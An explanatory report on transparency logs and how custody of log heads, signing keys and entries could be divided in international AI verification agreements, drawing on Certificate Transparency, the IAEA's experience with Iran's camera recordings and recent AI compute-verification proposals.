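# Custody and Witnessing of Logs in International AI Agreements

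## How a transparency log works

An international AI agreement could require data centers to log what their AI systems do, so that the other parties can later check whether anyone exceeded the agreed limits. Such a log is of little use if the state being checked can secretly rewrite it. Engineers working on website security faced the same problem some years ago and developed the transparency log, a list that its operator can add to but cannot otherwise change without leaving evidence. A short signed statement, called the log head, fixes the contents of the list up to a given point.

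Transparency logs now hold website certificates, checksums of software packages and encryption keys. No AI treaty uses one yet. If one did, its parties would have to decide who keeps the log heads and who holds the keys that sign them. This could be the operator alone, an international agency, rival states or several of these jointly. The choice would affect what a cheating state could get away with.

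### Why a signature is not enough

In the simplest arrangement, a data center adds a line to a file whenever it starts a training run and signs each line with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm who wrote it. The data center keeps both the file and the secret key. If a run later becomes embarrassing, the operator can delete its line, and the remaining signatures will still be valid. The operator can also write a harmless substitute, backdate it and sign it.

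Signatures guard against forgery by outsiders, and here the likely forger is the signer. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, describes the same weakness in the way companies now store signed records, including records of what their AI agents did. Each signature proves that the signer produced those bytes. It does not prove that nobody removed the record next to it, and an auditor cannot tell an honest archive from a curated one. (The draft is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and has no official standing.)

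Adding more signers gives only limited protection against tampering. *Proposal: Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019), written to protect developers who use the programming language Go from tampered code packages, considered having three or five organizations vouch for every package, with a majority deciding. That would have cost more, and an attacker who had secretly captured a majority could still have used the signatures sparingly, against chosen victims, without anyone noticing. The proposal instead put the records in a transparency log so that tampering could be detected.

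### Seven entries in a tree

Cryptographic hash functions make changes to a log easy to detect. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256, the function that certificate logs use. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording the runs of AI agents, Haber and Stornetta first chained records by their hashes to time-stamp them. Crosby and Wallach later arranged the hashes in a tree, which made it practical to prove facts about a very long log.

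Today's logs use a Merkle tree, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a specification for logs of website certificates, define with two rules. H stands for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

```
hash of an entry  =  H(0x00 ‖ entry)
hash of a pair    =  H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)
```

The differing first byte stops anyone from passing off a joined pair of hashes as an entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the list splits at the largest power of two below it, so seven entries split into four and three, and the three into two and one. With seven records, d0 to d6, the tree looks like this, drawn on its side with the root at the top left:

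```
root
├── k
│   ├── g
│   │   ├── a ── d0
│   │   └── b ── d1
│   └── h
│       ├── c ── d2
│       └── d ── d3
└── l
    ├── i
    │   ├── e ── d4
    │   └── f ── d5
    └── j ── d6
```

Each single letter is a hash. The operator hashes d0 to get a and d1 to get b, hashes a and b together to get g, and so on up to the root. The last record, d6, has no other record to pair with, so the operator pairs its hash, j, with i. The root depends on every record below it. If the operator edits d2, then c changes, and so do h, k and the root, so anyone who wrote down the old root can detect the edit.

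### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Suppose an inspector holds the root of this tree and a copy of d3, and wants to know whether d3 is in the log. The operator sends three hashes, c, g and l. The inspector does the rest alone:

```
d     =  H(0x00 ‖ d3)
h     =  H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)
k     =  H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h)
root  =  H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)
```

If the last line matches the root the inspector already holds, d3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. It discloses none of the other six records, which matters when the records are a rival's industrial secrets.

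A consistency proof lets an inspector check that the operator has not changed earlier entries. Suppose the inspector first visited when the log held only d0 to d3 and its root was k. The log now holds seven entries and has a new root, and the operator sends a single hash, l. The inspector hashes k and l together. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in their original order. If the operator had edited d2 in the meantime, they would have built the new root from a different k. They would then have to break the hash function to find an l that gives the new root when hashed with the original k.

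Four is a convenient starting size because four entries fill one whole branch of the tree. A proof from three entries to seven takes four hashes, c, d, g and l. The inspector rebuilds the old root from g and c, then combines the same two hashes with d and l to rebuild the new root.

This works only because the inspector kept the old head, k. If the operator had held the only copy, it could have edited d2, rebuilt the tree and produced valid inclusion proofs for the new version.

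The proofs stay short because doubling the length of a log adds only one level to the tree, and therefore one hash to an inclusion proof. The status page of a working certificate log, Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026), showed 1,032,404,185 entries on 1 November 2026, a little under 2 to the power of 30. An inclusion proof for any of them needs at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, while the log itself filled about 866 gibibytes of disk. A Cloudflare log (2026) had three times as many entries in April, and its inclusion proofs need at most 32 hashes. A consistency proof can need one more hash than the longest inclusion proof for the same log. A foreign ministry could therefore check a log of a billion entries without storing it or having permission to read it.

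### A real log head

Strictly speaking, what the inspector keeps is a root hash together with the operator's signature on it. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, prints a head from a small working service where people look up each other's encryption keys:

```
keyserver.geomys.org
2
HtFreYGe2VBtaf3Vf0AG0DAwEZ+H92HQqrx4dkrzk0U=

— keyserver.geomys.org FrMVCWmHnYfHReztLams2F3HUY6UMub3c5xu7+e8R8SAk9cxPKAB1fsQ6gFM16xwkvZ8p5aWaBf8km+M20eHErSfGwI=
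```

The specification for this format, *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, defines what each line means. The first line is the origin, a unique name for the log, which may look like a web address but doesn't have to work as one. The second line is the log's size, here two entries. The third is the root hash, 32 bytes encoded as text. A blank line comes next, and then the signer's name and signature. The whole checkpoint is under 200 bytes. The inclusion proof that Valsorda prints with it, for the log's second entry, is a single hash because the tree has only two entries.

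The format lets other parties add signature lines underneath, and a reader's software skips signatures from unknown keys. Witnesses check heads and then add their cosignatures on these lines. The head itself has no date, though heads in older certificate logs do. Cloudflare's, for example, consists of a size, a timestamp, a root hash and a signature, with no origin line.

Operators of certificate logs commonly start a new log every six months and close the old one. Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, closed one in June 2026 with 926,067,188 entries. Changing any of those entries would change the log's single root hash. The operator of a treaty log could likewise close it at the end of each reporting period.

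The operator must sign a new head only if a consistency proof can connect it to the heads the operator has already signed. The mathematics does not prevent an operator from breaking this rule by forking the log, which means keeping two versions for two audiences. Each audience would find that all the proofs it checked were valid.

### Certificate Transparency

The design comes from Certificate Transparency (CT), which Google pushed into use for the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate in which a company, the certificate authority, vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that bank. There are hundreds of root authorities, and a failure at any one of them can undermine the whole system. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) recounts how several have broken the rules for issuing certificates. In the worst cases, attackers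 could place themselves between a user and a website and impersonate the site. IPng, which runs certificate logs, traces the CT project to such attacks, after which nobody could simply trust an authority's word.

CT makes bad certificates visible but does not stop an authority from issuing them. The authority submits each certificate to public logs, whose operators reply with a signed promise to publish it within a set time, typically a day at most. Browsers refuse certificates that arrive without enough of these promises, usually two or three from different logs. Website owners, or services acting for them, check the logs for certificates the owners never requested. Treitz cites the case of Symantec, an authority whose rogue certificates appeared in the logs and could be attributed to it.

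RFC 6962 and its successor, RFC 9162 (December 2021), define the system. Treitz knows of no implementation of RFC 9162, so the logs that browsers rely on still follow RFC 6962. The seven-entry tree above is the same under both.

CT as deployed falls well short of its design in that browsers check a log's promise to include a certificate rather than the inclusion proof. Website owners expect a certificate within seconds and will not wait for the next head, and a browser that asked a log for a proof would reveal which site its user was visiting. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) concludes that users are largely back to trusting the log operators, with some spot checks by Google's Chrome browser. The Go team's software, by contrast, verifies an inclusion proof for every package it downloads from the public ecosystem. An inspectorate that can wait a day for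 its evidence also has little reason to accept promises in place of proofs.

### Who checks what

The operator runs the log and signs its heads. A reader is anyone who relies on the log. Readers check inclusion and consistency proofs against the heads they have seen. A witness receives heads and consistency proofs, and signs a head only if it extends the last one the witness signed for that log. Witnesses don't need to see the entries, but monitors read them and look for violations.

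Proofs and witnesses can establish that the operator ran a log honestly, but someone still has to read the entries to find out whether they reveal wrongdoing. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people who have verified a log in one sense easily believe they have verified it in every sense. It compares an unmonitored log to security cameras in a shop where nobody watches the screens. Monitoring is laborious because the monitor has to go through every entry. If it asked the operator for only the relevant ones, it could not tell whether the answer was complete.

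Who can monitor a log depends on what its entries contain. Only a website's owner knows whether a certificate for it is legitimate, but anyone can check that the Go log never lists two different checksums for the same version of a package. An entry about AI activity would fit neither case well, because the party who knows whether it is accurate is the one under suspicion.

The treaty case is also harder than CT because the same party may write the entries and run the log. In CT, certificate authorities and log operators have separate roles, though some companies do both jobs. According to Educated Guesswork, getting a bad certificate past the system would require a dishonest authority and two dishonest logs to work together. Newer logs such as Valsorda's combine the two roles. A monitored state that logged its own data centers would also hold both roles, so it would not need to collude with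 anyone to log a false entry.

### How AI activity would enter a log

An entry in the log can be the hash of a record, while the record itself stays in the data center. A laboratory or government therefore would not have to publish its prompts, model weights or training data, which none is going to do in a log that rivals can read.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to produce such hashes. Taps on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world would copy the traffic to a device that hashes it in batches, though nobody has built one yet. Only the hashes would go to the verifier. The operator would store the traffic for as long as the agreement required, and the verifier could later demand the data behind any hash. That data would go to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the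 verifier. According to the paper, 3,200 random demands would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was.

Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests logging random samples of the data passing between racks, servers or chips in a cluster and comparing them with the operator's declared workloads. *Right to History* (2026) proposes recording each action an AI agent takes on a computer in a log modeled on CT. That design is for ordinary software auditing, not treaties, but the entries would work the same way.

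In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, the verifier receives every hash. In Mih's draft, the hashes also stay in a log on the operator's premises, and only the log's heads leave. This requires transmitting much less data and reveals less, but it relies entirely on whoever receives the heads.

Keeping the original records at home and logging only their hashes creates two problems. First, a hash conceals a record only if outsiders cannot guess its contents. Valsorda found that hashing email addresses would not hide them, since an attacker could hash long lists of likely addresses and look for matches. A short entry such as "training run, 10,000 chips, 30 days" would be just as easy to guess, unless the operator mixed a secret random number into each one. Second, records get lost. Valsorda's service saves every original before logging its hash, because a monitor cannot distinguish a lost original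 from one that the operator refuses to show. Inspectors would face the same problem if a data center blamed a disk failure for a missing record, so an agreement would need a rule for how to treat missing records.

### What no log can show

"Lies can also be recorded in logs," as Transparency.dev puts it. An operator who trains a forbidden model and logs the work as customer service will have a valid inclusion proof for the false entry. But the operator must commit to that entry before anyone knows which ones the inspectors will pick, and cannot revise it when other evidence comes in. Inspectors have to get that evidence from outside the log.

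A log also cannot show that the operator entered every record. An inspector can confirm that the operator has handed over every entry between two positions in the log. But as Mih points out, a log does not rule out a second log, or records that the operator never logged. If the operator enters its records in a batch at the end of the quarter, it can drop the awkward ones first, and no later check will find the gap.

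CT has a remedy for this that an AI agreement would lack. Browsers reject a certificate that comes without a log operator's promise to record it, so a certificate that bypasses the logs is useless. An undeclared AI model runs just as well as a declared one, so any assurance that the log is complete has to come from outside it, from taps on the cables and from inspectors who have checked that there are no other cables.

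## What custody means, and what AI verification proposals say about it

Custody of a log covers four separate tasks: holding the secret key that signs the heads, keeping the heads, storing the entries (and the original records, if the entries are only hashes), and maintaining the list of public keys that readers accept. Whoever edits that list decides which log counts as the real one, but the list is easy to overlook because it usually sits inside the readers' software.

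One party can hold all four, but a treaty could also divide them. Suppose a laboratory in country A has to log its training runs, and a rival, country B, wants to check the log:

| What is held | Holder | What the holder could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | The laboratory | Lose, destroy or refuse to show records |
| Signing key | A's technology ministry | Sign a head for a false version of the log |
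| Heads | Country B | Detect changes to anything an old head covers, without being able to read it |
| List of accepted keys | The treaty's secretariat | List a new key, and so make a different log look genuine |

To change the record of last month's training run, the laboratory would need the ministry to sign a new head, and that head would still conflict with the one B kept. If the secretariat listed a new key for a false log, it could fool a country that joined the treaty later and had no old heads, but not B.

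Heads are tiny and disclose little, so it helps to have many holders. But each extra copy of a signing key gives someone else the chance to forge a head. Deciding how many parties should hold the entries is harder, because extra copies protect against loss but make the entries harder to keep secret.

### When the operator holds everything

Suppose instead that the laboratory holds all four. An inspector arrives after six months and finds a log of 90,000 entries. The signatures are valid, and so is every inclusion proof the inspector asks for. The laboratory may still have written the whole log the night before. A tree of that size takes about 180,000 hashes, which a laptop can compute in about a second. Without leaving any trace in the log, the laboratory could have:

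- edited the size or purpose of a training run
- deleted entries, or added entries for work that never happened
- changed the order of the entries and the dates written in them
- thrown away the old heads and signed new ones
- replaced the signing key and handed the inspector the new public key

Suppose the inspector had also visited after three months, when the log had 40,000 entries, and had taken away a copy of the head. If the laboratory has altered, removed or reordered any of the first 40,000 entries since then, it cannot produce a consistency proof. It can still rewrite the other 50,000 until the inspector collects another head.

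In general, the operator can rewrite anything it has logged since the last head left its custody. With one visit every six months, that could be half a year of activity. Sending a head abroad every Monday limits this to a week.

The inspector cannot recover the entries from an old head. If the laboratory wiped its disks, the inspector would know only that 40,000 entries had existed and what their root hash was. The inspector also has to keep the laboratory's signature on the head and the public key that verifies it. Otherwise the laboratory could deny having issued the head.

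### Iran's recordings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has dealt with a state that kept the records of its own activity. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency had cameras at Iranian sites, including workshops that made centrifuge parts. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions, Iran stopped giving the agency access to the recordings. The cameras kept running, and under a temporary arrangement Iran would store the recordings for three months. It said it would hand them over if the United States lifted the sanctions and erase them if not.

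Iran and the agency extended the arrangement once. From September 2021, inspectors could service the cameras and replace their storage media, but the media stayed in Iran under joint seals. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras as the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing the country.

The agency's inspectors kept visiting Iran's enrichment plants and measuring the declared uranium there under an older safeguards agreement. But they could not establish how many centrifuges Iran had built since February 2021, or how many rotors and bellows, which are centrifuge parts. They also could not reconstruct its production of heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Even a complete set of recordings would have ended in June 2022. The agency told its board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about all of these items, and later that it would not be able to restore it.

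An attack in June 2021 damaged the agency's cameras at a workshop in Karaj. When Iran later showed inspectors the equipment, the storage medium holding a destroyed camera's recordings was missing.

If each of the 27 cameras had sent a daily hash of its footage to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, the hashes would have totaled 864 bytes a day, and Iran could have kept all the footage to itself. If Iran had later handed over the recordings, the agency could have checked each one against its hash and found any that had been edited or replaced. The agency's modern cameras already sign their images, which makes footage hard to forge, but hashes in Vienna would also have established which recordings should exist. For the missing footage from Karaj, a hash would have shown only that a recording had once existed. Hashes also could not have helped the agency count the centrifuges that left a workshop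 after its camera was gone.

Keeping the recordings also gave Iran bargaining power. A state that held the original records behind an AI log would have the same advantage, even if its rivals held every log head.

### Who holds what in the AI proposals

AI verification proposals tend to leave the original records with the monitored party to preserve secrecy. They differ in what leaves the site and who receives it.

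Cankaya's working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes the division in some detail. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and is also the first author of the proposal to put taps on a cluster's cables. The paper assumes two hostile states, each colluding with its own companies. As in the earlier proposal, the monitored state keeps the traffic and only hashes leave. The hashes travel over an optical fiber that splits in two, so both states receive and store the same ones. The monitored state also writes a manifest, its own account of which hashes stand for which files. Because the rival relies on the taps, the monitored state recomputes every hash to check that no other data is leaving with the hashes.

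When the rival demands the data behind a hash, the monitored state takes the data to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility, where each side's machine repeats the computation. A result leaves those computers only if the machines agree. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the monitored state fails the check. Under such a rule, the lost storage medium at Karaj would have counted against Iran regardless of why it was missing.

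A rule that strict could also punish an honest state. Cankaya points out that a mismatch may come from a faulty chip or a cosmic ray, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. But if everyone dismissed mismatches as faults, a cheating state could use that as an excuse. The two states would therefore have to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending in a finding of either error or malice. The working paper does not specify what these investigations would involve.

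Cankaya also leaves open where the verifier would be, and asks readers whether some proxy for it should sit near the monitored facility or even inside it. The location matters for custody because, if the only foreign copy of the hashes were in a box inside the data center, the monitored state could seize the box and would again hold every copy. The hashes also pass through equipment that the monitored state controls, so it could withhold some. Cankaya suggests that the taps might sign running summaries of their hashes, which would in effect be log heads. The signing keys would then be in devices that one state trusts, inside a building that its rival owns, so guards and cameras would have to protect them.

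Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe an option that puts the signing key inside the AI chip. A security feature, secure boot, allows a chip to run only approved system software. That software could sign statements about the chip's work with a private key that the chip's owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence. Much depends on who approves the software. The chip's manufacturer usually does so at present, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer this authority to a chosen verifier. Nuclear arms control offers precedents for both international and national verifiers. The IAEA inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

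It is far from clear that a state could trust a key inside a chip that its rival had made. Baker and colleagues themselves list untrusted suppliers among this approach's severe security problems. Cankaya is more pessimistic and recommends that the field put little effort into processors that both sides can trust. Researchers have built hidden flaws into chips without adding components or changing the layout, and such flaws are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Taps seem safer for a treaty that must work soon, because each state can check them with its own hardware.

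Storing the original records raises a different set of problems, because some of them may be medical files or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the risk of leaks:

- The operator could encrypt the records and keep them in the data owner's own country.
- Large customers could store their own records and submit them on request.
- The operator could delete records after a few days, especially if no discrepancy had turned up.
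- The verifier could pick a random sample from the hashes, and the operator would store only the records behind those.

In the last of these, the verifier has to choose which records are kept. If a fixed rule required the operator to keep only records whose hashes fell within a certain range, the operator could make tiny changes to a forbidden record, such as adjusting a few pixels in an image, until its hash fell outside the range. Cost is little reason to delete records, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a large model on it.

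Early deletion would also defeat one purpose of Cankaya's scheme, which is to re-examine old records with better software, so that a cheat would have to fool tools that did not exist at the time of the violation. If the operator may delete its records after a week, the hashes held abroad will soon refer to data that nobody can produce. If customers hold the records instead, a laboratory could blame a customer for losing them. An agreement would therefore have to specify how long each holder must keep its records and who is responsible if they are lost.

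*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent custodian keep the log instead of the monitored party. The Internet Engineering Task Force is developing SCITT, a design for logs of signed statements, and Emirdag's draft applies it to companies whose AI agents make payments, sign contracts or handle regulated data. The draft is dated April 2026 and has an expiry date of 15 October. The company signs a record of each significant action and sends it to an "evidence custodian", which runs the log, returns a receipt, and must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. Auditors, regulators and insurers can then verify the records without the company's cooperation.

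Each record has a number and includes a hash that depends on the previous record, and the custodian must check this link before accepting a new record. A company that drops a record from the middle of the sequence therefore leaves a gap, but there is no gap if the company never records an action in the first place.

In this design, the company signs its records with one key and the custodian signs the log with another. The company must register its key with the custodian before submitting anything, replace it at least once a year, and enter each replacement in the log. In effect, the custodian holds the log's signing key, the heads, the entries and the register of company keys. The company keeps its own key and, where a record contains only a hash of some data, the data itself.

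This prevents the company from altering past log entries, but the custodian could now alter them. Emirdag requires the custodian to keep the log append-only and to show everyone the same version. Outsiders could not confirm that it had complied unless they kept their own copies of the log heads. The arrangement also needs a custodian with no stake in the matter. A bank and its insurer may be able to find one, but the United States and China would first have to agree on one.

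### Where US-China talks stand

Researchers have begun to discuss such arrangements for the two countries. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They write that finding practical arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, more testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

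Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and that "none of these records need sit with the developer alone". An agreement on those lines would rule out custody by the operator alone, but it would still have to name the other holders.

US-China talks on AI have not yet reached verification. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a publication from a security studies center at Tsinghua. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump,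 Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they did not settle their disputes over AI chips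 and export controls.

None of these reported commitments requires either country to keep a log or show its records to the other. Each government would decide what to report through the incident channel from records that only it could see, so custody would stay entirely with the sender. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

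The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. IFP cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

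## Forked logs and how comparing heads exposes them

Several countries could each hold heads of the same log and check that their own version only grows. They could not learn from these checks whether the operator has shown the others the same version.

Suppose a treaty allows country A one large training run at a time, and A secretly does two at once, in a northern and a southern data center. Inspectors from country B have seen the northern machines at work, and inspectors from country C have seen the southern ones. If A logs only one run, either B or C will notice that the log leaves out what its inspectors saw. If A logs both, it admits the breach. So A keeps two versions of the log that differ in a single entry, which places the one permitted run in the north in the version shown to B and in the south in the version shown to C.

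### Two versions of seven entries

Say the log has seven entries and the false one is the sixth, d5 in the tree drawn earlier. A prime marks whatever changes in C's version:

```
B's version                      C's version
d5   = "run in the north"        d5′   = "run in the south"
f    = H(0x00 ‖ d5)              f′    = H(0x00 ‖ d5′)
i    = H(0x01 ‖ e ‖ f)           i′    = H(0x01 ‖ e ‖ f′)
l    = H(0x01 ‖ i ‖ j)           l′    = H(0x01 ‖ i′ ‖ j)
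root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)           root′ = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l′)
```

A signs both roots. B and C each saved the head k when the log had four entries, and they now ask A to prove that the new head extends it. A sends l to B and l′ to C. Each country hashes k together with the hash it received and gets the root that A signed for it. They then ask for proof that the sixth entry, d5, is in the log. A sends both countries the same three hashes, e, j and k, because none of these depends on d5. All the proofs are valid, and B and C could check the other six entries without finding anything wrong.

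If B and C then compare heads, they will see that both have a size of seven but different roots. One list of seven entries has only one root, so A must have signed two different lists.

Two heads are consistent if a single list of entries could have produced both, with the smaller head covering the first part of the list and the larger head covering more of it. If no such list exists, the two heads form a fork, and no valid consistency proof can connect them. If the heads have the same size but different roots, anyone can recognize the fork from the heads alone.

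Heads of different sizes are harder to compare. If C's latest head covers only six entries, B can ask A for a consistency proof from six to seven, which A cannot produce. But A can blame a broken server, and B cannot show a third country that no proof exists. B and C can prove the fork without A by comparing their inclusion proofs for the sixth entry. The proofs show two different entries in the same position under heads that A signed, so the two heads cannot describe the same list.

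Other kinds of cheating look similar but leave different evidence:

| What the operator does | What its signed heads show | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows two readers different versions | Each reader's heads fit together, but not with the other reader's | The two readers, by comparing heads |
| Rewrites an entry that a reader's saved head covers | The new head conflicts with the saved one | That reader alone |
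| Promises to add an entry and never does | Nothing wrong | Whoever holds the promise |
| Hands out an old head as if it were new | Nothing wrong | Anyone with a newer head |

A rewrite also produces two conflicting heads, so it is technically a fork too, but there a single reader holds both of them.

A can never merge the two versions, because every later head that extends B's has d5 in sixth place and every later head that extends C's has d5′ there. A must therefore keep adding new entries to both versions and keep track of which country sees which. If B and C first compare heads a year later, they will still find the fork, provided each has checked that each head it received extends the one before. If A closes the log at the end of a reporting period, it no longer has to maintain the two versions, so the parties would need to compare the final heads of each closed log.

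### Gossip between browsers

On the web, billions of browsers would have to compare heads. According to Educated Guesswork, the original CT design expected them all to exchange heads, which engineers call gossip, but left the method to a later document.

In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) proposed what they believed were the first such methods. A browser attaches its latest head to an ordinary request to a website. The website's server replies with the largest head it has received, so users who never meet can compare heads through the sites they both visit. When two heads differ in size, the browser or server asks the log for a consistency proof before discarding the smaller one. Browsers exchange heads rather than the log's promises because the promises would reveal which sites their users had visited.

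In a second version of the protocol, each message contains two signed heads and the proof that connects them. Nobody signs consistency proofs, so a faulty proof that arrives on its own might come from the log or from a server that tampered with it. If both heads are attached, the recipient can check the proof immediately, and if the heads conflict with ones it already holds, only the log's operator can be responsible. If treaty parties exchanged the same bundles, they would not have to ask the monitored state for a proof each time.

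Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*, proposed a way to check log heads without adding work for browsers. Routers would copy any log heads that passed through them unencrypted. A separate machine would later request proof from the log that these heads were consistent with its current one. It would use a connection that hid which router the heads came from, so the log's operator would not know which version of the log to show. From measurements in about 3,500 networks, Dahlberg and colleagues estimated that if 32 of the internet's largest networks took part, they would cover 32 percent of the measured address space for traffic to Google's servers, and 58 percent for traffic to a log at NORDUnet, a Nordic research network.

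Neither scheme came into wide use. The Internet Engineering Task Force worked on a standard, but its draft, *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), which described three mechanisms, expired that July. According to Educated Guesswork, no browser is known to have implemented gossip. Browsers have no ordinary way to find one another, and many sit behind home routers that block incoming connections. The scheme with routers also needs heads to travel unencrypted, while most internet traffic is moving toward encryption.

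Gossip about heads also does little to protect browsers that accept a log's promise to publish a certificate and never check the certificate against a head. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) explains why checking later would be hard. The logs could not handle a request for every connection. A browser would also have to store each promise for up to a day, until the log was due to publish the certificate, and a malicious website could flood that store with genuine certificates to push out the bad one.

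### Chrome's audits

Google's Chrome browser checks a sample of the promises instead. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) dates the start of these audits to March 2021. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes a design in which the browsers of users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, along with the logs' promises, and Google looks for those certificates in the logs. Such audits can catch an operator who breaks a promise without forking the log, which comparing heads would not reveal.

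If each use of a bad certificate has a chance p of ending up in the sample, and an attacker uses the certificate n times, then the chance that Google receives it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This assumes that Chrome picks each use independently. Chrome's engineers told Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, that the browser samples one connection in 10,000. For an attacker who uses a bad certificate on 1,000 people, all of them in the sampled group, the result is:

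```
1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000  =  1 − 0.905  =  0.095
```

The attacker would escape detection more than nine times out of ten. With ten victims, the chance of detection falls to one in a thousand. One of the engineers told Lehmkuhl that the audits are not effective against a targeted attack but work well for catching unintended failures. The audits had recently caught the log Sabre 2025h1, which had not published certificates in time. Stark and Thompson add that attackers could avoid users who had opted in, or block the reports.

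Cankaya and colleagues used the same formula to calculate the detection rate for their cable taps. A treaty inspector can raise the odds of detection by demanding more records, but Google depends on an attacker picking a victim whose browser is in the sample.

### Identifying the culprit

A forked log may hide someone else's offense, and comparing heads may not reveal who committed it. In September 2026, Treitz and Robert Künnemann examined whether Certificate Transparency (CT) and its extensions would always identify everyone who had caused a violation, without blaming anyone innocent. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist in a given model. Their attacker controls the network and may corrupt certificate authorities and logs, but cannot break the cryptography.

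CT on its own can identify a dishonest certificate authority only if the log is honest. Adding gossip lets a monitor identify a log operator who forks the log, but not a dishonest authority. In the attack that Tamarin found, the operator gives a browser a certificate, a head and a valid inclusion proof, then gives the monitor a head for a version of the log without that certificate. The monitor compares the two heads and correctly blames the operator. But it never receives the certificate, so it cannot tell whether the authority issued it wrongly.

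Chrome's audits can identify both culprits because the browser sends the certificate itself, which carries the authority's signature. This holds only for the certificates Chrome audits, and only if the monitor, which in practice is Google, is honest.

In the treaty example, the two conflicting heads prove that A's key signed two versions of the log, but not why, or that A carried out a second training run. To learn about the second run, B and C have to show each other their sixth entries, one naming the northern data center and the other the southern. If the entries are only hashes, B and C also need the original records, which A holds. B and C should therefore save the entries and inclusion proofs they receive along with the heads. An agreement could also require each laboratory to sign its own entries. If the northern laboratory had signed d5 and the southern one d5′, neither could later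 claim that the ministry had invented its entry.

### Monitors that compare with each other

There are far fewer monitors than browsers, and according to Educated Guesswork, monitors can gossip without difficulty. *CTng*, a design by Kong, James and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, requires them to. Each log issues one numbered head per period and sends it to every monitor. A monitor forwards the first valid head it receives to the others, then waits. If a different head for the same period arrives, the monitor has two signed statements that prove the operator's misconduct.

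How long the monitor waits depends on how long messages take. Suppose every monitor can reach every other directly within ten seconds. A monitor that receives a head at noon forwards it, and all the others have it by 12:00:10. Any honest monitor that had accepted a different head by then would have forwarded it as well, and it would arrive by 12:00:20. If no conflicting head has arrived after twenty seconds, the monitor can conclude that no honest monitor has accepted one.

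Once it has also received and checked the entries behind the head, it contributes its share of a joint signature. Browsers would accept only heads with the joint signature, so the design, like cosigning by witnesses, aims to prevent forks as well as detect them.

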